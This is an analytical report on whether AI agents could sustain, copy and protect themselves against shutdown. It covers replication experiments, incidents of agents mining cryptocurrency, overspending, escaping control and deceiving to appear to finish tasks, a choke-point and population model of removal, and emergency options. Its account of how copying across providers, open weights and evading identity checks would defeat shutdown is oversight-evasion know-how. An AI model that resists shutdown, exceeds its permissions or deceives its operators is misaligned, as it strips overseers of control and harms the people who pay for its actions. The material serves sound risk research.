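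In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents solved 62 puzzles, earned 944 units and transferred energy 86 times. Thirty-four of the transfers went to agents that had too little for the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients lasted at least another day. The elected leader assigned the puzzles in half of these worlds, and the system assigned them at random in the other half. Leaders who controlled the assignments gave themselves a larger share of the puzzles. In one world of the wider experiment, an agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won the election, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

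The agents produced and traded, but they did not earn enough to sustain themselves. At the stated prices, their daily charges and model calls came to about 3,800 units, roughly four times their earnings, so they ran mostly on their starting energy.

The standard prompt included an instruction to survive. Zhang and Shang removed it in four worlds, and very little changed. All the agents still ran out of energy, and they rescued one another about as often as before. Deleting "survive" from a prompt may therefore have little effect if the agent still stops when it runs out of energy.

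In four other worlds, the agents could still see and transfer energy, but running out of it had no effect. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1. But the agents still competed for the puzzles, with 89 contested elections. They seem to have valued energy for what it let them do, and to have wanted work even when they didn't need it to keep running. Both results look more like ordinary task completion than a survival drive.

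The evidence is thin, though, because almost the entire fall in transfers came from two GPT worlds. The DeepSeek agents in the matching worlds had hardly transferred any energy to begin with, so their transfers had little room to fall.

### Copying under pressure

Most tests of copying measure whether a model can copy itself when told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would make too many copies when nobody had mentioned copying. The agents had a system administrator's usual commands and ran on Kubernetes, which companies use to run several copies, or instances, of a program at once. The researchers tested 21 models, counting three twice because those ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each made ten attempts at two tasks.

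In the load task, the agent's service became slow and the agent had to restore it. Three instances were enough. In the shutdown task, an automatic process kept removing instances of the service, and the agent's instructions made keeping the service available its "primary mission". The risk score combined three measures:

Φ = *S* × (½*O* + ½*A*)

*S* is the share of attempts in which the agent started at least one new instance, *O* is the share in which it started more than it needed, and *A* is a scaled count of all the new instances. More than half of the models scored above 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the safety threshold. Only six of the 13 models in the main results exceeded it in the shutdown task, so the overall figure presumably includes any model that exceeded it in either task.

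A high score doesn't mean that an agent was trying to survive. Starting more instances is the normal way to fix a slow service. In the shutdown task, the agent succeeded by setting up a separate deployment that the automatic process would not remove. The study calls this an escape, but the agent was also carrying out its instructions. Two thirds of the models never managed it. When the agent ran on a closed model, the new instance contained only the agent's program and settings.

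Taking more than the task requires is harder to excuse. Qwen-2.5-72B started 66 new instances over ten attempts at the load task, where Claude Sonnet 4 needed 20. But wastefulness isn't self-preservation. Qwen3-8B once expanded the first service in alphabetical order instead of its own, which would be an odd mistake for an agent trying to preserve itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether a threat changes how agents behave. They repeated the load task with four models and forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Then they kept the ban and told the agents that any that failed would be shut down and replaced. The table shows in how many of ten attempts the agent started new instances, with the total number of instances in brackets.

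| Model | No ban | Ban | Ban and threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 (32) | 2 (2) | 3 (10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 (20) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 (20) | 10 (20) | 10 (17) |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 10 (44) | 9 (35) | 9 (32) |

Zhang and colleagues' results barely support their conclusion that pressure to survive can make agents disregard restrictions. Across the four models, copying occurred in 21 of 40 attempts without the threat and 22 of 40 with it. The difference came entirely from o4-mini and could easily be chance. The paper also describes the Claude models as stable under pressure, but Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the ban every time, with or without the threat.

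The ban conflicted with the task, since an agent could hardly add capacity without using the cluster, and two of the four models nearly always put the task first. This is a concern for any operator who relies on a written limit, even if the agent has no interest in its own survival. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### What agents have taken outside experiments

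The best-known case of an agent taking compute comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, a model for coding and other work with software tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker until they compared the times of the alerts with their logs and found that an agent had started the activity. It had opened a connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

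The team called the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but they gave no motive. The agent may not have been ROME, because the account appears in a section on preparing training data, and the team used larger models to generate some of that data.

A later statement attributed to Alibaba gave a much less alarming account, in which a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. According to the statement, this all happened in an isolated test environment and had no effect outside it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which describes traffic to an external address.

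The agent misunderstood its task if the statement is accurate, or diverted compute for an unknown purpose if the report is. It didn't use the proceeds to pay for its own running in either version, so the case is weak evidence of a drive to survive. It is much better evidence that an agent with access to powerful computers can use them in ways nobody intended.

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI models had escaped the company's control and hacked another company, apparently to find information for their task.

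The purpose is clearest in a case from May 2026. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent wrote in its first message that its user had asked it to build an index of the network, and that its access to Amazon's cloud would expire the following week.

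Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent decided to scan them at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. It rented five large machines that could each handle 22.5 gigabits per second, more than five times its target in total. It then submitted its setup instructions repeatedly, which created duplicates of the whole system. The operator noticed about a day later, after a charge of $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

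The agent was buying resources for its task, and it spent far more than the operator expected. An agent trying to keep itself running would have spent as little as possible, since a bill of that size was likely to get it shut down. The operator had also given it full access to the cloud account, so it didn't steal or break into anything.

The agent did respect at least one limit. Its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories, so it asked DN42's administrators to register it. When they refused, it replied that it needed its user's explicit permission. There is no sign that anyone had given it a spending limit.

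## Which dependencies let people switch a system off

The operator of the agent that ran up the $6,531.30 bill could have stopped it by closing the cloud account, and Amazon could have stopped it by shutting down the machines. If the agent was calling a company's model, that company could have cut off its access. Any one of these would have worked, because an agent needs all of its supplies at the same time. A supply is a choke point if withdrawing it stops the agent, so an agent gets harder to switch off as it finds substitutes for those supplies.

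### What a running agent depends on

The times in the table are rough estimates of how long an agent would keep running after a supplier decided to act. They exclude the time needed to notice the agent or get a court order.

| Dependency | Who can withdraw it | How fast it stops the agent | Ability that would defeat the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Site owner, electricity company | Seconds, or days with backup generators | Collecting its own energy, or moving to another site in time |
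| Host machine | Owner of the machine | Seconds | Starting again on another machine |
| Cloud account | Cloud provider, account holder | Minutes | Opening accounts with other providers |
| Access to a closed model | Model company, holder of the access key | At the next request | Switching to another company's model, or running an open-weight one |
| Money | Operator, card issuer, marketplace, customers | When the reserve runs out | Earning or stealing money through several channels |
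| Identity | The person whose name is on the accounts, or a company that checks it | Hours to weeks | Passing identity checks without a sponsor, or finding suppliers that don't check |
| Hardware maintenance | Data centre or repair firm | Months to years | Hiring technicians, or moving before the parts fail |

Some of these abilities are much easier to acquire than others. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents built on the open-source program OpenClaw, points out that such an agent can switch to any model from any provider. A software agent has almost no way to generate its own electricity, but it rarely needs to, because moving to a machine in another building also keeps it running. A robot can't leave its body behind, so it depends more on power and repairs.

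Money is easiest to cut off when it passes through a company. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025), several financial firms now let agents buy things for consumers through ordinary payment networks or bank accounts, and a bank can block those payments. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. But the agent still has to find suppliers that accept the currency, and some coins have an issuer that can freeze them at a given address.

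Several other supplies depend on a verified identity, because banks and cloud providers may ask for one before they accept a customer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the ability to fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check crucial for a rogue agent to use traditional finance. An agent without that ability has to borrow a person's name, and that person can withdraw it.

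Withdrawing maintenance takes effect more slowly than withdrawing any of the other six dependencies. An agent with money could hire people to do physical work, and Qu and colleagues mention a platform, RentaHuman, that already lets agents do this. Every agent will always need somebody to make and repair computer chips, but no single company could withdraw that service everywhere.

*Personality Self-Replicators* also suggests stopping agents by exploiting security flaws in their own software, which doesn't require withdrawing anything. According to the essay, programs that agents have written will probably have many such flaws, but developers patch the popular frameworks quickly.

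### Closed and open-weight models

An agent that calls a closed model needs the developer's cooperation for every step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts, including monitoring its use, limiting the number of requests, cutting off a customer, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy.

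OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single site.

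Access to models ranges from use only by a company's own staff to full public release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the important boundary at the point where outsiders can download the weights. Until then, the developer can still shut the system down entirely. Once outsiders can download the weights, the developer can take down the download page, but people can still find copies that others have stored or reposted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer also can't make users install a fix.

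Whoever owns the machine running a downloaded model can still stop the model by turning the machine off. Releasing the weights therefore shifts the ability to shut the model down from one developer to thousands of strangers. Each of them can stop only their own copy, and some won't want to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer also can't monitor the copies, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

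An agent gains less independence by running its own model if that model is large. According to the same framework, the largest open-weight models still take considerable resources and expertise to run, so an agent that gives up its model supplier may need a much more expensive host. It may also get worse at its job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that leading open models were less than a year behind leading closed ones, but an agent that barely breaks even on the best closed model might lose money on a weaker one.

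An agent can also use an open-weight model without running it itself. Many companies host the popular ones, so an agent that loses its account with one company can call the same model through another. Each company can still refuse to serve the agent, but no single company can cut off its access to the model.

### The four levels in *Self-Sovereign Agent*

Qu and colleagues describe a minimum capability for each of their four levels of independence and comment on how people could stop the agent at that level. They use the term "choke point" only at level 2.

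At level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks under supervision. This level has no threshold to pass. The agent's sponsor can stop it by ending the program or cancelling its credentials.

A level 2 agent controls its own funds and can buy model calls, storage and server time. An agent reaches this level when it meets the break-even condition. Its choke point is that it still runs on a particular host or an account tied to somebody's identity. If the provider shuts down that host, the agent stops "irrespective of its balance", because once the program that holds the private key stops running, nothing is left to rent another server. Switching the agent off this way does require somebody to know where the host is.

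At level 3, an agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys, memory and operating rules to them, and keep running without human help, so losing any one machine doesn't stop it. An agent reaches this level when new copies start faster than people take old ones down. Qu and colleagues name no choke point at this level, though a wallet shared by all the copies would be one.

The level 3 threshold also assumes that people remove copies one at a time. Suppose an agent has a hundred copies at ten cloud providers, and all of them call the same closed model through the same account. The model company could stop all hundred at once, however fast the agent had been making new ones. This agent could meet Qu and colleagues' level 3 threshold without meeting their definition of persistence, which requires that no single actor can easily shut the agent down.

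A level 4 agent can also change its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo the ones that fail. Qu and colleagues give no numerical threshold for this level. They expect such an agent to change tactics when a platform acts against it, so a choke point that people create by tightening a rule might not last. They acknowledge that self-improvement is still difficult for agents and that attempts at it can break things that used to work. In April 2026 they knew of no agent that had reached this level.

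### The 2023 definition of ARA

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is an older standard for much the same thing. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced it in 2023, when they worked on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these without help:

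- earn an income, whether from honest freelancing or from crime online
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more compute
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

These abilities correspond roughly to levels 2 to 4. However, ARA requires a system to install its own weights, while Qu and colleagues count an agent that copies only its code and settings, which is far easier. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive at about 50 kilobytes, and the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the files would take 0.04 seconds to upload and the weights more than nine days. But an agent that copies only its files still needs a company to supply its model.

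The definition of ARA also doesn't require a system to be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left this ability out because they wanted to limit the risk from a model even if somebody leaked or stole its weights.

If an employee leaks a model's weights, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it can't get past the company's security, since the model no longer has to escape. Anyone who has the weights can give the model access to them and can retrain it to be better at making money or copying itself. A leak weakens the developer's argument less if the developer has shown that the model couldn't support itself even with access to its weights. The developer would still have to allow for retraining, so testing only the model it plans to release wouldn't be enough.

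The definition thus assumes that security has failed, which is sensible for a model whose weights would be worth stealing. The assumption is unnecessary for an open-weight model, because its weights are already public. But a closed model can be capable of ARA while its developer still has complete control over it. If the weights have never left the developer's servers, the developer can shut the model down by turning those servers off.

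Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, draws a related distinction between breaking out of a restricted environment and escaping fully. He writes that AI agents have already broken out of such environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical. If an agent breaks out but keeps calling its developer's model, the developer can still cut off its access to that model.

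### Three agents compared

The agent that fixes websites could be built in three ways. All three versions find their customers through one online marketplace, keep their earnings in one wallet, and rent their servers in their operator's name. The closed-model agent runs on one small server and calls a company's model. The open-weight agent runs its own model on one larger server. The copied agent is three copies of the open-weight agent, running at three cloud providers in different cities.

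Let *k*ᵢ be the number of suppliers that provide resource *i*, where any one of them is enough to keep the agent going. The smallest number of suppliers that would have to act to stop it is:

*m* = min(*k*₁, *k*₂, …)

A resource is a choke point if *k*ᵢ = 1.

| Dependency | Closed-model agent | Open-weight agent | Copied agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Host machine | 1 | 1 | 3 |
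| Cloud account | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model | 1 | Has its own | Has its own |
| Money | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Choke points | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The closed-model agent has seven choke points, controlled by four parties. The cloud provider controls four of them: the server, its power, its repairs and the account. The model company, the marketplace and the operator control one each. Any one of these parties could stop the agent alone. All of them except the model company could also stop the open-weight agent. The model company is still an important difference, because it was probably the only supplier that could read what the agent was writing.

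Copying removes four choke points, but the three copies still share their customers and the operator's name. The operator alone can close all three cloud accounts, with three requests. If the copies called a single company's closed model instead of running their own, that company would be a third choke point. If each copy had its own marketplace and its own identity, no choke points would remain, and *m* would rise to 3.

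The agents with fewer choke points cost more to run. Suppose each has $240 in reserve when the marketplace closes its account. If the closed-model agent costs $3 a day, it lasts 80 days without income. If a server that can run an open-weight model costs $1 an hour, the open-weight agent lasts 10 days and the copied agent a little over 3. The copied agent could shut down two of its three copies and last 10 days, but it would then depend on a single host again.

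### Whether there is a single threshold

Researchers disagree about whether an agent becomes independent at a single threshold or by degrees. Those who look for a threshold focus on the ability that removes the last choke point. The formula for *m* supports this view, because *m* = 1 whether an agent has seven choke points or one, and one supplier can stop it in either case. Once the last choke point is gone, several suppliers have to act together to stop the agent, and they may be in different countries or unwilling to help. For an agent that already earns its own money, the ability that matters most is probably setting itself up on new machines.

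Kinniment and colleagues argue that such a point also matters because, once a system can spread copies of itself outside human control, it becomes much harder to put an upper bound on what it could do. People then have to consider what many copies could achieve over years. A threshold is also convenient for developers, who can test for it and decide in advance what to do when a model reaches it.

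For others, independence grows by degrees and depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or how much of each would be dangerous. The main definitions also differ on whether the loss can be reversible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where people later regain control, while the *International AI Safety Report* includes only those where they have no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened.

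They recommend focusing instead on where people deploy a system, what they authorise it to do and what it can reach. These conditions can change *m* even if the agent stays the same. If the three cloud providers in the example began sharing lists of suspended customers, the copied agent's separate accounts would protect it much less. If one provider stopped checking identities, a copy there might no longer need the operator's name.

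*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives some support to the idea that independence is partly a design choice. It defines autonomy by the user's role and describes five versions of an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. The model and the request stay the same, but the user's role changes. A developer could likewise give the same model a wallet and a cloud account or withhold both. However, the levels concern supervision, and an unsupervised agent may still have all seven choke points.

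The formula also treats a supplier that can stop an agent in seconds the same as a marketplace whose decision takes ten days to have an effect. And it doesn't account for whether anybody is watching. For example, the operator of the agent on DN42 had every means of stopping it but didn't notice the problem for about a day.

Сизов (2026), in *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень*, a Ukrainian article on how agents might pay for compute, reports that engineers have so far contained rogue agents by shutting down the models, so those agents still depended on at least one thing that people could cut off. He describes finding and paying for compute, including passing identity checks, as the main obstacle for agents that might otherwise spread. In one recent case, an autonomous AI hacker spent two weeks trying and failing to steal access to advanced models from the search company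 Perplexity.

The main weakness of relying on an agent's surroundings is that a capable agent may be able to change them. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting more permissions. An agent that persuades an operator to open a second cloud account has removed a choke point without any of the technical abilities in the ARA definition. Limits on permissions therefore work best when the people who grant permissions understand what they allow the agent to do.

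Each view is partly right, because whether people can still stop an agent depends on both its capability and its surroundings. The line between agents that one supplier can stop and agents that no single supplier can stop is real, but a laboratory test can't locate it permanently, because it depends on which suppliers exist and what they check. Qu and colleagues, who describe independence as a spectrum, argue that central control by cloud providers and governments affects how common self-sovereign agents become, "not existence". They may be right, but the controls would still be worth keeping, because a few such agents would be easier to deal with than thousands.

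The two views differ most clearly on an agent running inside an AI company. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more plausible there than on the open internet, according to Сизов. The company already has powerful computers, the model weights and software set up to run them, so an agent would not need customers or a forged identity. But the company also controls nearly everything the agent uses, so by the count of choke points this agent is among the easiest to stop, provided somebody at the company notices that it is running.

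## When removing self-sustaining agents becomes hard

If an agent has no choke point, people have to remove its copies one by one or in groups, and it may make new copies while they work. The outcome depends mainly on whether a copy lasts long enough to pay for its own replacement.

### Copying against removal

Biologists use a simple population model for organisms that reproduce and die at random, and it works for agents too. Let *b* be the rate at which each copy makes others, and *d* the rate at which people remove each copy, both per day. An agent that pays for its own servers can copy itself only as fast as it can save:

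*b* = daily surplus / cost of setting up a copy

The setup cost might include a month's rent on a server, some new accounts and a small reserve. If a copy has a surplus of $10 a day and setting up a new one costs $500, *b* is 0.02 per day, so each copy produces one new copy every 50 days on average.

If *b* is no greater than *d*, the population always dies out in the end. If *b* is greater, it may survive. Let *q* be the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. Either people remove the copy before it reproduces, which has probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or it reproduces first. In that case there are two copies, and both their lines have to die out. So:

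*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] *q*²

The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. The chance that a line has died out by a given day starts at zero and rises toward the smaller solution. So when *b* is greater than *d*, the line survives with probability 1 − *d*/*b*. With *n* copies at the start, the chance that at least one line survives is 1 − (*d*/*b*)ⁿ.

| Average time to removal | Survival from one copy | Survival from five copies |
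|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 0% |
| 50 days | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | 17% | 60% |
| 100 days | 50% | 97% |
| 200 days | 75% | 99.9% |

The threshold is 50 days because a copy needs that long to save $500. Taking away enough of an agent's customers to halve its surplus would move the threshold to 100 days, which helps as much as finding its copies twice as fast. Qu and colleagues use the same condition for level 3, which begins when new copies start faster than people take old ones down.

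Even when people remove copies faster than the agents make new ones, removing them all can take a long time. If there are 100 copies at the start and each runs for 30 days on average before people remove it, there is an even chance that at least one is still running after about ten months. If removal takes 100 days instead, the population doubles only about every 69 days on average, which leaves time to react if somebody is watching.

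Noticing the agent may take longer than stopping it. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). According to a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026), the company missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. At the rate in the example, a copy has an 8% chance of paying for another within four days and a 34% chance within three weeks. Both periods are under the 50-day threshold, but those agents were using OpenAI's models, and a company might take much longer to find an agent that had never been its own.

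### When one decision removes many copies

The 97% in the table applies if finding one copy doesn't help anyone find the others. Suppose instead that all five copies call a closed model through one account, and the model company closes that account after 100 days on average. Each copy still lasts 100 days on average, but they all stop together. The chance that any copy is running after a year is less than 3%, however many the agent has made by then.

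Spreading the copies over two cloud providers helps the agent only if it can get back in after a provider throws it out. Let *c* be the rate at which each provider finds the agent and closes all its accounts there, and *r* the rate at which copies at one provider re-establish themselves at the other. The average time until the agent has no copies left is:

3/(2*c*) + *r*/(2*c*²)

If each provider acts after 100 days on average and the agent can never return, it lasts 150 days. If it needs ten days to return, it lasts 650 days, and if it needs only one day, it lasts about 14 years. If each provider acted twice as fast, the 650 days would fall to 200. But if the providers shared what they found and closed all accounts at the same time, the agent would last only 100 days, even if they acted no faster.

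### What happened to botnets

The closest historical precedent is the removal of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control through a much smaller number of servers. Defenders can clean the hijacked computers, which belong to thousands or millions of people, or take down the control servers.

| Botnet | What defenders did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | Internet carriers cut off the company hosting its servers in November 2008 | The operators regained control about two weeks later |
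| Rustock | Microsoft and US marshals seized servers in seven cities in March 2011 | It didn't return |
| Kelihos | Microsoft cut off its control addresses in September 2011 | New versions kept appearing until police arrested the operator in 2017 |
| GameOver Zeus | Police and companies in several countries took over its network in mid-2014 | A new version appeared within six weeks |
| TrickBot | Microsoft and its partners disabled most of its servers in October 2020 | It was still active a year later |
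| Emotet | Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 | It returned after ten months |

Cleaning computers one at a time was slow. Microsoft counted about 1.6 million infected computers after the Rustock seizures and about 700,000 three months later. If owners cleaned them at a steady rate, a computer stayed infected for about 110 days on average. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari et al., 2015) found that another botnet, Conficker, was still on about a million computers six years after it appeared, although nobody was using it any more. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

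Seizing the control servers worked much faster once the preparation was finished. The police action against Emotet took only days, but German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018. Police then used Emotet's own servers to send infected computers an update that removed the program that April.

Botnets grew back when their operators were still free and had some way to reach computers again. Computers infected with Srizbi were programmed to look for new instructions at a changing list of web addresses. The security company FireEye worked out the list and registered the addresses before the operators did, but it stopped because of the cost, and the operators registered the next ones. Emotet came back when TrickBot installed it on computers that TrickBot already controlled.

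The operation against the TrickBot botnet was a race of the kind the population model describes. Microsoft identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators brought 59 more online within days, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of those. In total, the defenders disabled 120 of 128 servers, but the botnet survived because its operators could buy more.

This history supports the point about shared dependencies, since defenders did best when they removed everything a botnet relied on at once, and badly when they left a remnant that could rebuild. If an agent has no operator, it's less clear what would replace an arrest. A surviving copy with a wallet and the keys to its accounts would be in much the same position as a botnet operator who is still free, and police would have to find the machine it ran on.

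### Why costly processors matter

Small malware can copy itself far faster than anyone can remove it. In January 2003, the Slammer worm initially doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had infected most vulnerable computers. It spread this quickly because its whole program was 376 bytes and ran on ordinary servers at no cost to its author.

An agent that runs its own large model needs expensive processors, which greatly lowers *b*. Suppose a machine with eight data-centre processors rents for $20 an hour, or $480 a day. To have a surplus of $10 a day, a copy has to earn $490, so a fall in income of just over 2% would stop it from reproducing. If the machine's owner wants a month's rent in advance, a new copy costs $14,400, which would take almost four years to cover with a surplus of $10 a day. To make a copy every 50 days, as in the first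 example, the agent would need a surplus of $288 a day.

An agent could avoid paying rent by hijacking machines, but there are far fewer suitable machines than home computers, and someone is paying a lot for each one. Their owners have good reason to investigate when their own work slows down, whereas the owner of a home computer in a botnet may never notice.

An agent that keeps only its instructions and notes, and calls a closed model with a stolen access key, can spread almost as easily as malware until the model company cancels the key. For now, agents that don't depend on a single company tend to be harder to copy. Good models that run on a single gaming computer would weaken both limits, because there are many such computers and few owners monitor what runs on them.

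### Whether a determined effort would succeed

Some researchers think that agents with roughly human-level abilities could survive even if governments tried hard to remove them. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Elizabeth Barnes, found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale. Suitable processors are spread around the world, in gaming computers as well as data centres, and some companies rent them out with hardly any identity checks. An agent could pay people to buy processors in shops or to set up a company that orders them. Its copies could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own accounts and security, so that finding one wouldn't lead investigators to the rest. Criminal networks and insurgencies organised this way have often lasted for years under heavy pressure.

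In the population model, dividing into separate groups makes removals independent, which raises five copies' chance of survival from almost zero to 97%. Dividing helps only if each group also earns more than it spends.

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) thought that the danger was neglected and that the world was approaching a point of no return. He called for a nonproliferation treaty.

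Some argue that governments can cut off a self-sustaining agent's supply of processors. It may be hard to stop an agent from making money through crime, but to spend that money on compute it has to deal with companies that governments can regulate. Governments could require identity checks for large rentals and track where the most powerful chips go. Others answer that millions of untracked processors are already in use, and that some countries would keep looser rules to attract business.

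Both sides could be right, because a large population is easier to notice than a small one. Suppose the removal rate is 0.01 a day for a single copy and rises by 0.0001 for each additional copy. If *b* is 0.02, the population grows to about 100 copies and then levels off. Tighter controls on processors would shrink it and might eliminate it, but a small remnant could survive for a long time. Clymer and colleagues' case is much stronger for such a remnant than for agents that control a large share of the world's compute.

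A different objection, persuasive as long as the leading AI companies keep improving their models, is that survival alone does little harm. Hidden agents would spend much of their effort on staying hidden and would have far less compute than those companies, so they would fall further behind. Expert hacking or control of important systems would be more dangerous than the ability to rent a server. But if the companies agreed to slow down because their models had become dangerous, uncontrolled agents would not be bound by the agreement and might catch up. Their existence could also make companies less willing to slow down.

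Others expect people who run agents for profit to enter the market before rogue agents do. If an agent can earn more than it costs to run, somebody will start a business with thousands of them, use the income to rent more servers and have the agents do most of the setup. Competition among such businesses would push the price of the agents' work down toward the cost of the compute. A rogue agent selling the same work would then have almost no surplus, so its *b* would also be close to zero.

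This is a good argument about honest work, and the low earnings of today's agents are consistent with it. But it is less reassuring about agents that rely on fraud or stolen compute, because lawful businesses don't compete for that income. Such businesses would also make rogue agents harder to identify, because renting servers and starting copies would be normal behaviour for an agent. A court could, however, order the owner of such a business to stop.

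### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), the American research institute RAND examined what a government could do if all this failed. The paper assumed an AI that had spread or was about to spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considered only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, which excludes the measures people would try first, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

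The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses through electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse induces about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, and large computing centres may be better shielded than homes and hospitals. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The detonations would wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for a first strike.

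Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. The United States could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but many of those operators are foreign. It could also shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired, but an AI could still connect using the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the network would involve more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and, by one count, over 1,500 exchange points. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it.

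An internet shutdown stops an AI from spreading, but it leaves existing copies running. It would lower *b*, and it might lower *d* too, since people would have to organise the removal without the internet. But a software agent that earns its money online would lose its customers, and the open-weight agent from the earlier comparison would then last ten days. Vermeer is considering a much more capable AI that can function without human maintainers, so his pessimism doesn't fully apply to an agent that merely pays its own bills.

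Vermeer's remaining option is to send software after the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the processing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter could have far more compute, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI relied on hijacked machines. But to win, it might need so much independence that people would lose control of it. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative, and they would add to the self-copying software already spreading.

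He concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries beforehand. That planning is still incomplete. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who or what was responsible. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for the period after control is lost, which very little earlier work covers. It separates containing an AI from neutralising it,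 and includes preparations to reduce the damage.

### Agents inside AI companies

The best evidence on how far current agents could get comes from a pilot assessment that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR is a nonprofit that grew out of the team that defined autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored their agents.

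METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026) examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents keep working on their own although no person has approved this or knows about it. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

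The "motive" in this finding is the narrow one of finishing a task or appearing to have finished it. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to do this, and extra compute can help them do it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

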